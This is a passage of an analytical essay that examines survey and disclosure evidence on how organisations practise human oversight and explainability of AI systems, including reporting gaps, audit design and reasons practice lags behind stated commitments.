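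Respondents also have to decide what counts as oversight, which could be a board committee, a written policy or a person who watches outputs and can override them. Stanford HAI's example of human oversight is an employer that has someone review every rejection by a hiring tool, tells candidates that it uses AI, explains the key factors and lets them ask a human to reconsider. This example includes explanation, so a company that measured itself against it might report only oversight when it practises both.

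"Explainability" is an equally loose term. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), by the Australian research firm Fifth Quadrant, finds that the most common practices concern technical documentation. It concludes that organisations put "technical explainability" ahead of governance, although technical documentation provides transparency more than explanation.

The definition of an incident can greatly affect how many are reported. In the survey of about 500 organisations, 8% reported an AI incident, while in McKinsey's larger survey 51% of respondents whose organisations used AI reported at least one negative consequence. The first survey counted only incidents that caused harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. The second also counted inaccurate outputs that caused trouble for the company. Neither figure measures how many mistakes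 overseers caught before anyone was harmed.

People also tend to overestimate their organisations' progress. An earlier BCG survey found that 55% of respondents overestimated the maturity of their responsible AI programme, according to BizTechReports' *Latest News & Executive Interviews*. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* reports that 58% of Australian organisations were confident in their human oversight, but only 23% had fully implemented it. So at least 35% were confident in oversight they had not fully implemented. Some may have had good reason, such as using AI only for minor tasks, but a gap that large makes confidence a poor guide to practice.

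Even results from a single survey can be hard to compare over time. BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research* (2022), a press release about a survey of 1,093 executives, gave a headline figure of 25% with comprehensive programmes. BCG's 2026 article gives 16% for the same year. The latest figure is also 25%, so comparing the two headline figures would suggest that nothing had changed since 2022.

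VentureBeat's *Responsible AI is a top management concern* suggests an explanation by describing the 25% as a share of the respondents whose organisations treated responsible AI as a top priority in practice, about 47% of the total. These respondents would account for 12 of the 16 percentage points, and the other four could come from organisations with different priorities. If so, the increase from 16% to 25% is real.

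The firms that publish these figures also sell help with the problems they identify. In its article, BCG recommends testing tools from its own technology division, though one is free and open source. McKinsey reports that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI are more mature and gain more from AI. But in Stanford HAI's figures, 41% of companies with revenue of $30 billion or more expected to spend that much, while most companies with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Company size could therefore explain much of the pattern McKinsey reports. The consultancies' data may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell to these companies.

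### Evidence from outside the company

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) analyses what 2,972 companies disclose publicly, rather than asking them about their practices. About 44% say they have an AI strategy and 40% report that their board or one of its committees oversees AI, but only 12.4% report a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. Most (72%) do not report any kind of AI impact assessment.

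Therefore, at least 27.6% of the companies, or about 820, report oversight by the board but no policy on human oversight of the systems themselves. A board committee can decide whether the bank should use a credit model, but it can't notice that the model has the wrong figure for Ana's debts.

The 12.4% reflects what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A hospital group may have radiologists check every output and never mention it in an annual report, while another company may publish a policy that nobody follows. The comparison between the two kinds of oversight is more informative, because companies that write about AI evidently find it easier, or more attractive, to describe their committees than their overseers. The data cover only the project's pilot year, so they can't yet support the claim in Thomson Reuters's summary that AI adoption and meaningful human oversight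 are drifting further apart.

Companies may have good reasons not to publish something voluntary, but Australian government agencies have less excuse, because government policy requires them to publish a statement about their AI use and appoint an official accountable for it. The statements should be clear, consistent and easy to find, preferably through a link on the agency's homepage. Researchers working with the country's information commissioner looked for these statements, and their main finding is the title of their article, ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*.

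This is better evidence than a survey answer, because the researchers searched for the statements themselves. It is also a fairly easy test, since writing a statement takes much less work than explaining individual decisions or training overseers. An agency that hasn't written one may well be neglecting harder duties. But a careful agency can have a bad website, and a well-written statement doesn't show whether staff catch errors.

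Regulators also survey companies, which may be more careful about what they tell them. A company's admission of a weakness to its supervisor is more credible than a boast in a consultancy's survey. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms behave. Its 2024 survey with the Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, found that 75% of the 118 firms covered already used AI. Nearly half of those using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

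techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) adds that 55% of the firms' uses of AI involved automated decision-making. These figures have the same gap as McKinsey's, because they don't show whether the systems that firms only partly understand are the ones making decisions. A partial understanding may also be enough. An overseer who knows a fraud detector's error rates and can call the customer to check a payment may not need to know more about the detector.

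Workplace records and interviews come closer to showing what overseers do. The lenders' near-automatic refusals in the SCHUFA case and the 17 developers' trust in passing tests both suggest that oversight can become cursory. Neither shows how common this is or whether better explanations would have changed it.

### What a useful audit would record

To find out whether explanations and oversight work together, an auditor would need more than the rejection rates that MIT Sloan Management Review recommends tracking. For each decision, the bank's system could record whether the officer opened the explanation, how long she spent on the case and whether she overrode the model. Someone else would then have to recheck a random sample of cases, without seeing her decisions, to find out which of the model's outputs were wrong.

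Such a log can also mislead, because officers probably open explanations when a case looks difficult. Suppose the model makes 100 errors, 50 in easy cases and 50 in hard ones. Officers catch 30 of the errors in the easy cases, where they don't open the explanation, and 20 in the hard cases, where they do. The log then shows that officers catch 60% of errors without explanations and 40% with them, so the explanations look harmful. But if officers would have caught only 10 of the errors in the hard cases without explanations, the explanations doubled the number they caught there.

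The bank could avoid this mistake by withholding the explanation in randomly selected cases and comparing the results. A second officer should check those cases before any decision takes effect, so that the test doesn't harm any applicant.

### Why might practice lag behind opinion?

In Stanford HAI's figures, 59% of people in charge of responsible AI named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle, 48% named limited resources, and 41% named uncertainty about regulation. Only 14% named a lack of support from executives. The respondents have an interest in larger budgets, but the costs are real. A bank that spent three minutes reviewing each of 1,000 daily loan decisions would need 50 hours of work a day, or ten officers reviewing for five hours each. That much review may be worthwhile for loans, but it is hardly worthwhile for film recommendations.

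Unclear responsibility is another common explanation. McKinsey found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly those with specialist AI governance roles or ethics and audit teams, scored up to 2.6 for maturity, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. But only 5% of organisations said that no business function had primary responsibility. Even if all of them rose from 1.8 to 2.6, the overall average would increase by 0.04.

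Responsibility may be less clear further down. The information security team is the most common owner of AI governance, at 21% of organisations. Its staff know how to keep intruders out of the bank's systems, but they can't be expected to judge whether Ana should have got a loan. At the top of a company, it may be unclear who the overseer is, because few people are in a position to question a chief executive's reliance on a chatbot the way a manager can question a junior employee's. Deloitte reports that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions, and suspects that oversight hasn't kept up.

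Companies may also lack tools that work. In the survey of about 500 organisations, 38% named technical limitations as a main obstacle to responsible AI, up from 32% a year earlier. Gaps in tools and controls for responsible AI kept 36% from using AI agents at full scale, by their own account. This is consistent with the experiments, in which many heat maps and written reasons failed to help people spot errors. A company that tried such a tool and saw no benefit would have good reason not to buy another like it.

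Oversight is also harder when an organisation buys AI from another company, because the buyer can't examine the inner workings of the supplier's model, or even learn much about how the supplier tested it, unless the contract allows it. BCG (2023) reported that 53% of organisations relied entirely on AI tools from other companies and that such tools caused 55% of all AI failures. The second figure doesn't show that bought tools are worse, because it depends on how many of them are in use. If they made up 70% of all tools in use, they would fail less often than tools companies build themselves.

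Suppliers also seem to be disclosing less. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on a transparency index for developers of large AI models fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The biggest gaps concerned training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. A lender whose loan officers use a model would find it useful to know what data the model learned from and how it has failed elsewhere, though the loan officers don't need to know how much computing power went into it.

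Reviewers may be losing the skills they need. BCG's *When a Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that asking employees to review AI outputs can create a false sense of security, partly because of automation bias. Reviewers who do less analysis of their own may also get worse at recognising bad analysis. The 59% who report gaps in knowledge and training could include organisations where this has happened, but the question doesn't separate skills that people have lost from skills they never had. A single training course might be enough to teach a missing skill, but skills that fade through disuse need regular practice. A hospital could check for lost skills by giving its radiologists a few scans each month without the AI tool and tracking their accuracy.

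Finally, some companies may be right to do without explanations. In the 2026 McKinsey survey, chatbots were the AI tools companies had scaled up most widely. An employee who asks one to shorten an email can read the result and judge whether it is good. A retailer can compare a sales forecast with actual sales a week later. Neither needs to know how the system produced its output, so many of the 64% of organisations that don't consider explainability a relevant risk may have judged their own situation correctly.

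If that were the main reason, though, companies that skip explanations should have other ways to find errors, such as thorough testing, monitoring and review of uncertain cases. The surveys suggest that many don't. BCG found testing underdeveloped, and Fifth Quadrant reports gaps between confidence and practice in testing and monitoring, similar to the one in human oversight. Its more recent data, in *AI Governance*, show that most Australian organisations have a committee and a strategy but almost nothing to detect or correct failures. A third of organisations plan to start monitoring their models for performance drift, and a quarter plan to add oversight of autonomous systems.

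At least 13% of the organisations in Stanford HAI's figures call explainability a relevant risk and do nothing about it. A considered judgement that explanations don't matter can't account for their inaction either. Some may have looked for an explanation tool and found none that would help their reviewers. That would be a defensible reason not to buy one, but it wouldn't justify leaving reviewers without error rates, access to the underlying records or enough time to use them.
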